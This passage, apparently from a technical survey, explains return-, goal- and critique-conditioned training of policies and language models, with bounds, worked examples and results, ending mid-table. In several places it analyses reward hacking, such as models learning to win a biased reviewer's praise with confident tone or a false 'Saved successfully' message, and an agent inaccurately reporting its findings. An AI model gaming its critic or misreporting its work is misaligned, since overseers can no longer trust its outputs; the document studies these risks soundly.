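Return conditioning did no better at the game 2048 when its data grew from 5% of the recordings to all five million steps. Its result on Connect Four depended heavily on the network. When a simpler network replaced the transformer, the result fell to 0.24, while ESPER's stayed at 0.99. But ESPER needs a decent model of how the environment responds, and training two networks against each other can be unstable. When an environment has no randomness, each episode can form its own cluster, and ESPER then becomes the same as ordinary return conditioning.

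### A bound on the shortfall

Many tasks involve a little chance, so it is useful to know how much a little chance costs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound for a return-conditioned policy with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Episodes last H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The bound is

requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

It rests on three assumptions:

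- **Coverage.** From every starting state, the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least α.
- **Near-determinism.** At every step, the reward and the next state follow a fixed rule, except with probability at most ε. The starting state may still be random.
- **A consistent target.** The target falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in the decision transformer.

Suppose a task has ten steps and a maximum return of 10, and the environment departs from its rule once in 1,000 steps. If one episode in ten achieves the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2. If only one in 100 achieves it, the limit is 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. Rarity and chance compound each other, because the rarer a return is, the more likely the episodes that achieved it were lucky. If the environment never departs from its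 rule (ε = 0), the bound on the shortfall is zero, however rare the return.

Small examples show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. In one of them, a good action has a 99% chance of returning 1 and a bad action has a 1% chance, but the data contains the bad action 99 times as often, so each action accounts for half the successes. A policy conditioned on success therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always picking the good action would average 0.99. The user can't fix this with a different target, because 0 and 1 are the only returns that occur.

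With limited data, poor coverage can be a problem even in deterministic environments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which useful returns are so rare that learning them takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, where H is the number of steps. A 20-step task would need about ten billion. They also built a navigation task with a rewarding goal surrounded by a larger ring of penalties. Random walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so the data contained few or no episodes with a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to earn one.

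The consistent target also limits what the policy can achieve. If one recorded episode starts well and another finishes well, a better policy would combine the good start with the good finish. A policy with a consistent target can't do this in general, because its target always matches the remainder of some complete episode in the data. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the consistency requirement. At each step, its method conditions the policy on the highest return-to-go in the data from the current state. In a deterministic task, this lets the policy switch from one recorded episode to a better one halfway through. In a task with random outcomes, the rule needs care, since the highest return recorded from a state may have been due to luck.

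### Requested and achieved scores

The bound concerns the gap between the return a user requests and the return the policy achieves, which researchers have measured directly. Chen and colleagues reported that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they plotted, and almost identical on some, including the simulated running robot HalfCheetah. More recent measurements are less favourable.

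In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) studied policies that take two targets, one for reward and one for safety cost. A user who sets the cost target at the permitted limit wants the policy's cost to stay at or just below it. The policies exceeded the limit on some tasks, were far too cautious on others, and on the rest did both at different targets. The researchers extend the earlier bound to continuous rewards and split the gap between target and result into two main parts: a random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes, and a bias that depends on how random the environment is and how well the data covers the target. They leave the trained policy unchanged and search carefully for the target that produces the desired result.

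In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) compared return-conditioned policies on nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running. They requested returns across the whole range and calculated the root-mean-square error between the requested and achieved scores. Two of the methods, QT and QCS, also train the policy to choose actions with a high estimated value. Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a penalty whenever a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value.

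| Method | Average score when asked for a high return | Average error across all targets |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS achieve higher scores than the decision transformer but follow their targets less well. Yang and Zhang attribute this to the methods pushing the policy towards the most valuable actions, whatever the user requested. A method can therefore get better at achieving high scores while getting worse at following the target, or the reverse.

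A policy can miss a target either by ignoring it or by being unable to reach it. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the decision transformer's best score was 42.6 and its error was 29.2. If the targets run evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that always scored 42.6 would have an error of 29.8. This is close to the measured value and fits Yang and Zhang's observation that the model hardly responded to its target. But a policy that followed every target perfectly up to 42.6, and stayed there for higher ones, would still have an error of 25.1, so most of the measured error would remain. The same calculation for Q-ALIGN DT, whose best score was 65.3, gives an error of 11.8 for following every target up to that limit. Its measured error was 12.4, so it seems to follow its target almost exactly up to its best score. Differences in the range of targets may also explain part of the disagreement with Chen and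 colleagues about HalfCheetah.

In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduce the gap by checking actions before the policy takes them. Their method proposes many actions for targets near the requested one. A second part of the network estimates each action's return, and the policy takes the action whose estimate is closest to the request. On three robot tasks, this check lowered the average error from 26.2 to 16.2, from 12.9 to 10.4 and from 28.6 to 12.0. Pei, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the mismatch at each step is at most the distance from the target to the best proposed action, plus twice the largest error in the estimates. Proposing more actions reduces the first term but not the second. If the estimates are consistently too high for some kind of action, the check will favour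 that kind whenever the user asks for a high return.

### Robots conditioned on an improvement label

Recent work in robotics replaces the target score with one of two labels. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, train a model to output movements given camera images, a written instruction, and the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". An action's *advantage* is how much better things went after it than average for that situation.

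The team first trains a separate network, the value function, on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. From the images and the instruction, it predicts how long the robot will take to finish the task, and a likely failure lowers its prediction. The advantage of an action is then

rewards over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

If the result exceeds a threshold, the action gets the positive label. If, for example, the robot's arm swings up and crumples a shirt it has just folded, the value drops and the action gets the negative label. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels, and it receives the positive label when deployed.

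For each new task, the team starts with demonstrations, all labelled positive. The robot then practises, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. The team retrains both networks on the enlarged data and can repeat the cycle. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. These gains come from practice, corrections and conditioning together, so we can't tell from them how much conditioning contributed. In a separate comparison, conditioning did significantly better than a more traditional way of training the policy on the same kind of value estimates.

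Amin and colleagues' method deals with luck in a similar way to ESPER. Its value function predicts an average over many attempts, so a lucky finish doesn't make a clumsy movement ten minutes earlier count as good. Luck within the next few steps still affects how a movement is judged. The method also controls how strongly the condition affects the policy by moving the threshold for a positive label. Frans and colleagues instead exaggerate the condition's effect when the policy acts, but Amin and colleagues warn that strong exaggeration can lead to aggressive movements.

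This is close to conditioning a language model on praise. The condition is a short piece of text, people make the original judgement, and the policy learns from bad actions as well as good ones. The main difference is that the robot's label applies to one short movement, while a reviewer's "flawless" applies to a whole function.

### Lenient critics and biased critics

The gambling game has a direct counterpart in code review. Suppose 40% of a model's functions work, and the reviewer judges them accurately except on one day in five, when the reviewer is in a good mood and calls everything "flawless". The reviewer will call all of the working functions flawless, along with 20% of the broken ones. Among the functions called flawless, 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12) = 77% work. A model conditioned on "flawless" will write broken code 23% of the time, because the reviewer's good mood led to some broken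 code getting that label.

Averaging solves this problem. If the reviewer judges each function on many different days, working functions average 100% and broken ones 20%. A model trained on those averages and asked for 100% writes only working code. Few people review the same function many times, but a network trained to predict verdicts from the code does something similar, because the code doesn't show the reviewer's mood.

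Suppose instead that the reviewer has no moods but has a steady bias, and always calls broken code "flawless" if it has neat documentation and a confident tone. Such code averages 100% praise, the same as working code. By Paster and colleagues' test, a policy can achieve this praise consistently, because the code alone determines the verdict. A policy could therefore fully meet the conditions of their theorem while writing only broken functions with neat documentation and a confident tone.

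Averaging can even reduce accuracy. In the earlier example with four types of function, conditioning on a single "flawless" raised accuracy, although the reviewer praised wrong, polished code slightly more often than correct, polished code (85% against 80%). If we instead label each function with its average verdict and ask for the highest label, 0.85, accuracy falls to zero at once instead of over many rounds, because only wrong, polished code has that label. Single verdicts are random enough that both types often receive "flawless", but only one type has the highest average, however small the difference. With the other reviewer, who praised wrong, polished code only 40% of the time, correct, polished code has the highest average, so the same request gives 100% accuracy.

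Whether an error is random or steady can also depend on who does the judging. Averaging over reviewers removes a preference for long variable names if one reviewer likes them and another dislikes them, but it doesn't remove a trust in confident tone that every reviewer shares. The people who mark a robot's attempts could share a bias too. If they all accepted shirts with the creases folded out of sight, the value function would count those shirts as successes, and movements that hide creases could earn the positive label.

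The benchmark scores can't show whether a policy would pursue reward or success when the two differ, because in these benchmarks the return is also the measure of success. A HalfCheetah policy is rewarded for running forwards, minus a penalty for effort, and the researchers judge it by the same sum. In Connect Four, the score is whether the player won. A policy that learned to do the task would therefore get the same results as one that learned to produce whatever the reward function counts. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this risk in 2021, warning that someone with bad intentions could design rewards that lead to unintended behaviour, because the model acts according to the return it is asked for.

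Two of the recent studies measured something other than the return. Yang and Zhang tested whether policies trained on HalfCheetah's usual reward could run at a specified speed. They converted each speed into a target return, and Q-ALIGN DT scored −142, against −765 for the decision transformer (closer to zero is better). The target return therefore gave good control over the robot's speed, but the test doesn't show what the policy would do if the reward were a poor guide to success, because the researchers chose each target to suit the speed they wanted. Pei and colleagues tested their method on a simulated medical task and counted harmful side effects separately from the return. Changing the target made the treatment more cautious or more aggressive, with a trade-off between the return and the risk of harm that the return alone would not have revealed.

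## Relabelling attempts with what they achieved

A return-conditioned policy can learn from a bad episode because the episode's low score is accurate. *Hindsight relabelling* applies the same idea to goals. It replaces an attempt's original goal with one it did achieve, so a failed attempt at one goal becomes a successful example of another. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

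### One missed target

In one task, a simulated robot arm pushes a box to a target on a table. The policy receives the positions of the arm, the box and the target. The reward at each step is −1 if the box is away from the target and 0 if it is at the target.

Suppose the target is 20 cm to the right of the box, and the arm pushes it only 10 cm. Every step gets a reward of −1, just as if the arm had never touched the box, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost nothing from the attempt.

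Hindsight experience replay stores the attempt twice. The first copy keeps the target at 20 cm and a reward of −1 at every step. The second copy has the same movements but moves the target to 10 cm, where the box stopped, and recalculates the rewards, so the last step earns 0. Moving the target afterwards is legitimate because the target affects what the arm does but not how the box slides when the arm pushes it.

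The second copy's label is true by construction, because a fixed rule sets the goal to the box's position in the final state. Andrychowicz and colleagues assume that every task they relabel has such a rule, a function m that maps each state s to a goal m(s) that s satisfies. Nobody has to judge whether the push was skilful, because even a clumsy push that moves a box 10 cm is a correct example of moving a box 10 cm. A second network estimates how well each action serves each goal, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates rather than simply copying the push.

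The learning algorithm solved three robot tasks almost perfectly with relabelling (pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air) and none of them without it. In a simpler test, the agent had to flip a row of switches to match a target pattern. The algorithm solved this for up to 13 switches without relabelling and up to 50 with it, even though 50 switches have about 10¹⁵ settings.

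The researchers also tried rewarding the arm for bringing the box closer to the target. The arm failed to learn any of the three tasks this way, with or without relabelling. They suggest that closeness differs too much from the actual condition for success. They also suggest that penalties for pushing the box the wrong way discourage exploration, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

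### When chance did the work

Even when the label is true, a model can learn the wrong lesson from an attempt that succeeded by luck. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) constructs a counter-example by giving an environment one extra action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there.

Suppose there are 100 places, so a jump reaches the requested one 1% of the time. After relabelling, every jump also counts as a successful attempt to reach the place where it landed. If half of the training examples keep their original goal and half get the new one, jumping seems to work about 50% of the time. Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight experience replay overestimates the value of jumping for every goal, and in their experiments the agent learned to jump every time. Each label correctly recorded where the agent landed, but the labels made jumping look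 like a good way to get there, much as lucky wins made the gamble look good in the earlier one-step game.

They also prove that this bias vanishes in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable from every starting point. If an action reached a goal once, it will do so again from the same state. For random environments they propose a different, unbiased algorithm, but its estimates are noisier.

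Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, correct a problem in the relabelling itself, which they describe as survivorship bias. Suppose a robot can take a short cut across a square that has a 75% chance of stopping it for good, and it always reaches the goal if it gets across. Of the attempts that use the short cut, only the successful crossings are relabelled with that goal, so those examples don't show the risk of being stopped.

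By Bayes' rule, relabelling multiplies the frequency of a next state s′, after action a in state s, by

P(goal reached later | s′) / P(goal reached later | s, a)

For a successful crossing, this is 1 / 0.25 = 4, so successful crossings are four times too common. The relabelled data contains no failed crossings, so reducing the weight of the successes is not enough. USHER therefore also pairs attempts with goals drawn at random, regardless of what the attempt achieved. If half of the examples for this goal come from each source, 62.5% show a successful crossing and 37.5% show the robot stopped. USHER's formula gives the successes a weight of 0.4 and the failures a weight of 2, which restores the true chances of 25% and 75%.

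In a simulated driving task, hindsight experience replay learned to run a red light, while USHER learned to wait. When a robot had to throw a ball at a target with a 50% chance of wind, USHER succeeded 75% of the time and hindsight experience replay 55%. The two methods did equally well on robot-arm tasks without randomness. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per training update, and its proof assumes that the policy can observe everything that affects what happens next.

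### Instructions in place of positions

For a language model, the goal is usually an instruction. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a model the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and a script compares its final answer with the known correct answer. If the model's answer is wrong, the script changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The researchers then train the model on the answer paired with the instruction that fits it, and repeat the cycle. Chance is less of a problem here than for a robot, because the script always gives the same answer the same grade.

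This label is as factual as the position of a box, but less informative. A push that falls 10 cm short still shows how to reach a point near the target, while a wrong answer shows only what to avoid, so the model has to learn from it by contrast. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a training term that makes each answer less likely under instructions it does not fit.

They tested FLAN-T5-large, a small model of the time, on twelve reasoning tasks. Training with relabelling raised its average score from 26.8% to 67.7%. Training only on the correct answers, with otherwise the same settings, gave 56.2%, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm gave 34.7%. On one task, following five objects as people swap them, relabelling scored 61.2% and both alternatives scored 15.6%. On sorting words alphabetically, relabelling and training on correct answers both scored 3.4%. Part of the gain came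 from other components, such as a term that keeps the model's answers varied. Without that term, the score on recognising geometric shapes fell from 90.3% to 47.2%.

*Chain of Hindsight*, from the same year, used people's preferences instead of an answer key. Liu and colleagues put a "Bad" answer and then a "Good" one to the same question into one training text, so the model learned to write the better answer after seeing the worse one. They hid up to 5% of the earlier words at random to stop the model from copying.

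They hired 75 people to compare the model's summaries of online posts with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences.

| Quality judged | Preferred Chain of Hindsight | Preferred reinforcement learning | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Coherence | 47.9% | 31.6% | 20.5% |
| Coverage | 49.2% | 28.9% | 21.9% |

Accuracy here means that the summary's statements appear in the post, so it is close to a question of fact. Chain of Hindsight's lead was smallest on accuracy, as we would expect if preferences teach a model to write readable summaries more than true ones. But compared with a model simply trained on the preferred answers, its lead was larger on accuracy (16.4 points) than on coherence (13.4). Chain of Hindsight also did better on an automatic measure of word overlap with reference summaries, so the raters' opinions were not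 the only evidence of its advantage.

### Facts and opinions

A relabelled goal can be a fact about the outcome, such as "the file was saved", or an opinion about it, such as "excellent work". Zhang and colleagues label an answer "wrong" if it doesn't match the answer key, while *Chain of Hindsight* labels an answer "good" if a person preferred it.

Training a feedback-conditional policy can be seen as hindsight relabelling with accurate labels, because the reviewer did call the work excellent. But the only goal the attempt certainly achieved was getting the reviewer to say "excellent work". The policy therefore learns how to elicit that opinion, whereas a policy trained on factual labels learns how to bring about the outcomes they describe.

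Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts to write a report and save it. It saves the file in 60 of them, and it ends those 60 and 20 others with the message "Saved successfully". If a program checks the disk and labels the 60 attempts "the file was saved", a policy trained on these labels and asked for a saved file will save one. If a reviewer reads only the closing message and labels all 80 attempts "excellent work", a policy trained on those labels and asked for excellent work will fail to save the file a quarter of the time, because 20 of the 80 praised attempts gave the message without saving the file.

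A factual label protects only against errors about that fact. A policy asked for a saved file may produce an empty one, but the user can see that the request didn't mention the contents and ask for a file that contains the sales figures. The user has no such clue when asking for "excellent work", because nothing in that phrase shows the reviewer's bias towards trusting the closing message.

Users also sometimes want opinions. If the task is to write something enjoyable, readers' opinions are evidence of success, and no simple rule can determine from the text whether people will enjoy it. An opinion can also depend almost entirely on facts, as when a reviewer calls code excellent only after it passes a complete set of tests. One way to test how factual a label is would be to give the same output to a different reviewer and see whether the label changes, as a verdict might but a record of the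 disk's contents would not.

### When a model judges the facts

Many labels are in between, because a model decides whether a fact holds. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, relabels failed attempts by language-model agents to use websites and software tools. No fixed rule can turn the record of such an attempt into a request that it fulfils, so language models do most of the work in four stages:

1. A classifier, which can be a set of keyword rules or a language model, sorts the failures by type and severity. It discards those with nothing to recover or with major errors, such as invented observations.
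2. An extractor lists what the attempt achieved, using only what the websites or tools returned.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new request that the attempt would fulfil. A second model from another developer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then compares the request with the record, under instructions to accept it only if the record clearly supports every claim. GPT-4o-mini gets up to three tries. If none passes both models, the program can still keep a label that only the first model accepted.
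4. A program turns the accepted pairs into training data. Some of this data teaches the model that the new request fits the attempt better than the original one did.

To measure the effect of the second model, three doctoral students judged a sample of the labels without seeing the models' confidence scores. Ding also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the second check. WebArena consists of tasks on websites, and ToolBench tests the use of software tools.

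| Measure | First model only | With second model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels, WebArena | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Task success, WebArena | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Valid labels, ToolBench | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| Task success, ToolBench | 71.0% | 72.6% |

The second model roughly halved the share of false labels but improved task success only slightly. The gain on WebArena was 0.8 points, which is fewer than two of the 200 test tasks. The label samples were also small, with about 10 false labels out of 169 before the check and 4 out of 137 after it. If the smaller sample is part of the larger one, as seems likely from the counts, the second model rejected 26 valid labels to remove 6 false ones.

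Relabelling as a whole helped much more than the second check. Training only on successful attempts gave 17.8% task success on WebArena. Without a confidence threshold, 15% of the labels were false and task success was 22.3%. Replacing the new requests with random ones still gave 20.4%. Accurate labels therefore seem to explain most, but not all, of the improvement over 17.8%.

One of Ding's published examples shows how a factual label can go wrong. The user asked for a list of open issues on a software project that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them for recent updates, got eight, and reported that there were no old ones, though its counts implied three. The new request was for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it because the website had returned all 11 with that information, but the agent mentioned only eight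 in its closing report and gave no details. The attempt fulfils the new request only if retrieving information counts as giving it to the user.

How much harm such errors do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Ding offers a rough lower bound on the gain from relabelling:

p × gain from a valid label − (1 − p) × harm from a false one

where p is the share of valid labels. At 97.1%, a false label would have to do about 33 times as much harm as a valid one does good before relabelling stopped being worthwhile. But the bound assumes that the errors are independent. If both models treat retrieved information as delivered, the errors will be concentrated in attempts where the agent finds the right information and reports it badly. Among 1,000 labels, 29 false ones may be a small share overall and still be most of the labels for attempts of that kind. For those attempts, the policy learns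 what convinces the two models, just as it would from an opinion.

In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a similar kind of label for robots. If a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts in a roll of tape instead, a model that can process images and text is given the video and writes "put the tape in the bowl". It then judges whether each attempt in the same batch fulfilled that new instruction. A gripper hovering beside a mug can appear to be holding it, so the researchers instruct the model to look for signs of contact. The model may answer "Nothing" when the robot did nothing of interest, and "unsure" when it cannot tell whether an attempt succeeded. Removing either option made the method less effective.

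On a physical robot, success at the original task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for ordinary reinforcement learning. People judged success for both methods, so a policy that had only learned to exploit the video model's errors would not have scored that well. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, the method reached 94%. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions among batches of attempts, leaving the movements and rewards unchanged, success fell to 0%. The instructions therefore had to match what the robot did, but the experiment does not show how many were correct.

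Xu and colleagues also kept the reward for the original task during training. Their adaptation of Zhang and colleagues' method, which imitates relabelled attempts, reached only 1.5% on one set of simulated tasks after 20 training steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 22.8% and their own method 29.1%. Their adaptation may not have been the best version of that method. Still, rewarding the original task discourages behaviour that only looks right to the video model, which training on the judge's labels alone does not do.

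## Models trained on critiques and quality labels

A feedback-conditional policy learns to produce whatever earned a given opinion, so much of what it learns depends on how closely the critic's opinions follow the facts. Luo and colleagues used a critic that could see the right answer to every problem. Cui and colleagues' critic, by contrast, had no answers to check against and judged web documents by a general standard of good writing and teaching.

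### Training on praise and criticism alike

Luo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no chat training, and a collection of 251,000 mathematics problems. The first stage has three steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each problem. The researchers drop every problem where all eight are right or all eight are wrong, and keep one right and one wrong answer to each of the others.
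2. GPT-5-nano reads the problem, the answer and the reference answer. In a single response it writes a casual comment such as a user might make, a more careful review, and a score from 0 to 10.
3. The model reads the review and the problem, and trains to produce the answer. Right and wrong answers count equally, and only the words of the review distinguish them.

The reviews work like ratings expressed in words, so they are less informative than the word "critique" suggests. GPT-5-nano's instructions limit the summary to adjectives and adverbs and forbid any mention of where an answer goes wrong or how to improve it. For example, a review can say that the reasoning is incomplete but not which step is missing.

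The researchers then use the numerical scores, but only to pick out favourable reviews, which they put in a pool. During testing, they pair each question with a review drawn at random from this pool.

Bootstrapping uses the same pool. In each round, the model receives 2,048 problems and writes four answers to each, conditioned on a favourable review. GPT-5-nano then reviews the answers, and the model trains on each answer paired with its new review instead of the original favourable one. If three of the four answers to a problem are right, those three become examples of what to write after praise, and the wrong one becomes an example of what to write after "incorrect".

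The main comparison was with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method. It samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GPT-5-nano also provided these scores. The researchers trained another model on correct answers only. The table shows average accuracy, with separate training runs for mathematics and general reasoning.

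| Training | Five maths tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Critiques, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, then bootstrapping | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The first stage did slightly worse than training on correct answers alone, so keeping the wrong answers did not yet help. In mathematics, nearly all of the improvement came from bootstrapping. The final 38.7% is best read as a tie with GRPO's 38.4%, because the bootstrapped model scored higher on three of the five maths tests and lower on two, and ordinary changes of settings shifted its average by far more than 0.3 points. With 512 problems per round instead of 2,048, for example, it averaged 35.3%.

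Casual comments worked almost as well as careful reviews. Training on them gave 32.8% instead of 35.3%, still well above the starting model. This may not show that such a method can learn from the vague reactions of ordinary users, because GPT-5-nano wrote the casual comments with access to the reference answer. In one published example, the imaginary user is unsure about the logic but notes that the final answer matches the number they were expecting. Real users who don't know the answer would give the model less information.

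### What changes with the condition

After the first stage, Luo and colleagues tested the model on MATH500 with four different reviews as the condition.

| Review in the condition | Accuracy | Answers with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
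| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The accuracy of the off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly depended on the review it was told to expect, and its responses barely changed in other ways. Their average length stayed between 632 and 661, and none contained code, even when the review mentioned code.

The code column contains evidence of how unstated biases could enter. As expected, the model wrote code when the review mentioned it. But it also wrote code in 55.6% of its answers when the review called them incoherent and incomplete, and in only 22.7% when the review was all praise, though neither review mentions code. Answers with code were presumably more common among the badly reviewed ones, either because the model made more mistakes in them or because GPT-5-nano disliked them. Whatever the cause, asking for praise also made the model write code less often, which a user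 could not have predicted from the review's wording.

Three of the four reviews describe the answer as correct or accurate, yet accuracy under them ranges from 53.9% to 68.5%, compared with 63.8% for the untrained model. Since GPT-5-nano had the right answers, the ideal policy from Bayes' rule would be right almost every time on any problem the model can sometimes solve. The real model falls far short, probably because it can't determine while writing whether its answer will match the reference. It can only imitate what correct answers tend to look like. The request for superfluous code seems to have led it to write in a style that often went with mistakes.

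Compared with the untrained model, praise raised accuracy by about 5 points and criticism lowered it by about 47. The gap between the two conditions is weak evidence that the model learned more mathematics, because a model needs mathematical skill to write a correct answer but not to write an incoherent one.

### Praise for concision

Many of the favourable reviews in the pool praised brevity, which made bootstrapping unstable. When conditioned on concision, the model wrote short answers. GPT-5-nano described those answers as concise, and the model trained on them with that description, so "concise" meant something shorter in the next round. Luo and colleagues found that the average answer length kept shrinking and the training loss became erratic.

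The process doesn't stop by itself, as a small calculation shows. Suppose answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 600 words and a standard deviation of 100, and the critic's chance of saying "concise" halves with every extra 350 words. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on "concise" lowers the mean by about 20 words and leaves the spread unchanged, so the next round lowers it by about 20 again. After ten rounds, the answers average about 400 words, although the critic's standard never changed and the critic never asked for that length.

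The stated taste for brevity reinforced itself. Because it was in the wording of the reviews, Luo and colleagues could remove it by deleting the reviews that mentioned length from the pool of conditions. The answers then grew steadily longer, as they did under GRPO. This may support the view that reliable mathematics needs long reasoning, as they argue, but their comparison tracks length and training loss, not accuracy. GPT-5-nano also judged completeness without using the reference answer, and may have rated longer answers as more complete. If so, an unstated taste for length remained after the reviews were deleted.

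### The claim about reward hacking

As evidence that their method avoids reward hacking, Luo and colleagues report that GPT-5-nano's scores for the bootstrapped model fell behind those for the GRPO model as training went on, although the two models were about equally accurate.

GRPO scored higher than the bootstrapped model but was no more accurate, so its extra points probably came from other qualities that GPT-5-nano graded, such as clarity and rigour. This suggests that GRPO had begun to fit the critic's tastes, but since the two models were equally accurate, there is no sign that this did any harm. The bootstrapped model's lower scores are also unsurprising, because it was never trained to raise them. The equivalent measure for that model would be how often it earned the kind of praise it was asked for. By that measure, its shrinking answers are closer to reward hacking than anything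 reported about GRPO, because the critic kept approving of concise answers while their length collapsed.

The experiment also gave reward hacking little chance to occur. GPT-5-nano had the reference answer, so a wrong answer could hardly pass as correct by sounding confident. A reviewer who reads code without running it has no such protection. GPT-5-nano could still be persuaded about qualities such as clarity and rigour, but the maths tests ignore these because they grade only the final answer.

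Luo and colleagues state that their method requires feedback to be "non-deceptive", meaning that it follows the critic's actual distribution of responses. A sincere critic with a bias meets this requirement, so the requirement does not protect against unstated biases.

### Quality labels in pretraining

Researchers marked training text with its quality before they used written critiques. Quark (2022) scores a model's own outputs, sorts them into bands by score and trains the model with a token for the band in front of each output. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) used conditioning on scores in pretraining to make text less toxic, among other aims. SteerLM (2023) conditioned a model's answers on ratings of several qualities, including helpfulness and humour.

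Cui and colleagues use such labels to make models more capable. In Introspective Training, their method, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B scores each training document from 1 to 5 on five axes: writing style, expertise, educational value, density and accuracy of facts, and efficiency. It then gives an overall score and a critique of one or two sentences. The model being trained sees either a label (from "low" to "high") or the critique, followed by the document, and learns to predict the text as usual.

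People and other models wrote these documents, so the corpus replaces the reference policy. The model learns what kind of document receives a given verdict rather than which of its own attempts received it.

Accuracy makes up half of one of the five scoring axes, and the instructions also reward obscure facts and content that assumes prior knowledge. One of the published examples is a worksheet on the logic of "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California". The judge found it accurate, well organised and as concise as possible, but gave it only 3 overall because its facts were common knowledge and its prose was dry. A model trained on such judgments can learn a preference for advanced material and polished prose along with any preference for truth.

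In the main experiment, a 7.5-billion-parameter model continued its training on a mixture of about 106 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers added labels or critiques only to mathematics and code documents, which made up about 15% of the source material. The first column of results is for a model that trained on the same mixture without labels or critiques and saw a critique only at test time.

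| Test | No annotations | Labels | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 29.7 | 41.2 | 59.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 48.7 | 51.6 | 46.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 46.0 | 50.5 | 54.9 |
| MBPP (code) | 49.8 | 60.0 | 60.9 |
| Average of eight tests | 49.6 | 53.1 | 55.7 |

Both kinds of annotation helped on average, but the advantage of critiques over labels comes almost entirely from GSM8K. Across the other seven tests, critiques led by only 0.4 points on average. On MATH, the model trained on critiques scored 5.1 points below the one trained on labels and 2.2 points below the one trained without annotations. GSM8K is also unusual among these tests because the training mixture contained its practice problems.

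Results were also mixed when the model trained further on code alone. Critiques raised the HumanEval score from 35.7 to 45.9 but lowered the MBPP score from 49.6 to 47.5. Cui and colleagues blame the rubric, which was designed for prose and has no criterion for whether code works.

Labels still helped larger models trained on far more data, with exceptions. The researchers further trained a 12-billion-parameter model on code after it had already seen 18 trillion tokens. It scored 70.0 on HumanEval with labels and 59.7 without them, but 55.3 on MBPP with labels and 60.0 without. Further training on mathematics lowered the model's GSM8K score from 92.1 to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them, so the labels reduced the loss but did not improve on the original score.

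Gains were smaller in the later stage where models train on example conversations. On one such dataset, labels raised the average from 43.7 to 45.4. Labels based on a ranking raised it to 46.1. To produce the ranking, the judge compared documents in pairs and a statistical model combined the results. The instructions for these comparisons also required the judge to verify the final answer, which the original rubric did not, so the extra gain could come from the ranking, the checking, or both.

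Cui and colleagues also tested whether discarding the poor documents would be enough. They trained models on mathematics documents from only the top quality level, the top two levels or the top three, all with labels. The model trained on only the top level began to get worse as training went on, while the others kept improving. As in the Atari experiments with decision transformers, mediocre examples were useful when the best ones were scarce.

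### Asking for the highest quality

If the model had learned to associate better labels with better work, asking for "high" should give the best results. The next table shows the results of one model trained with labels under each possible request.

| Label at test time | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
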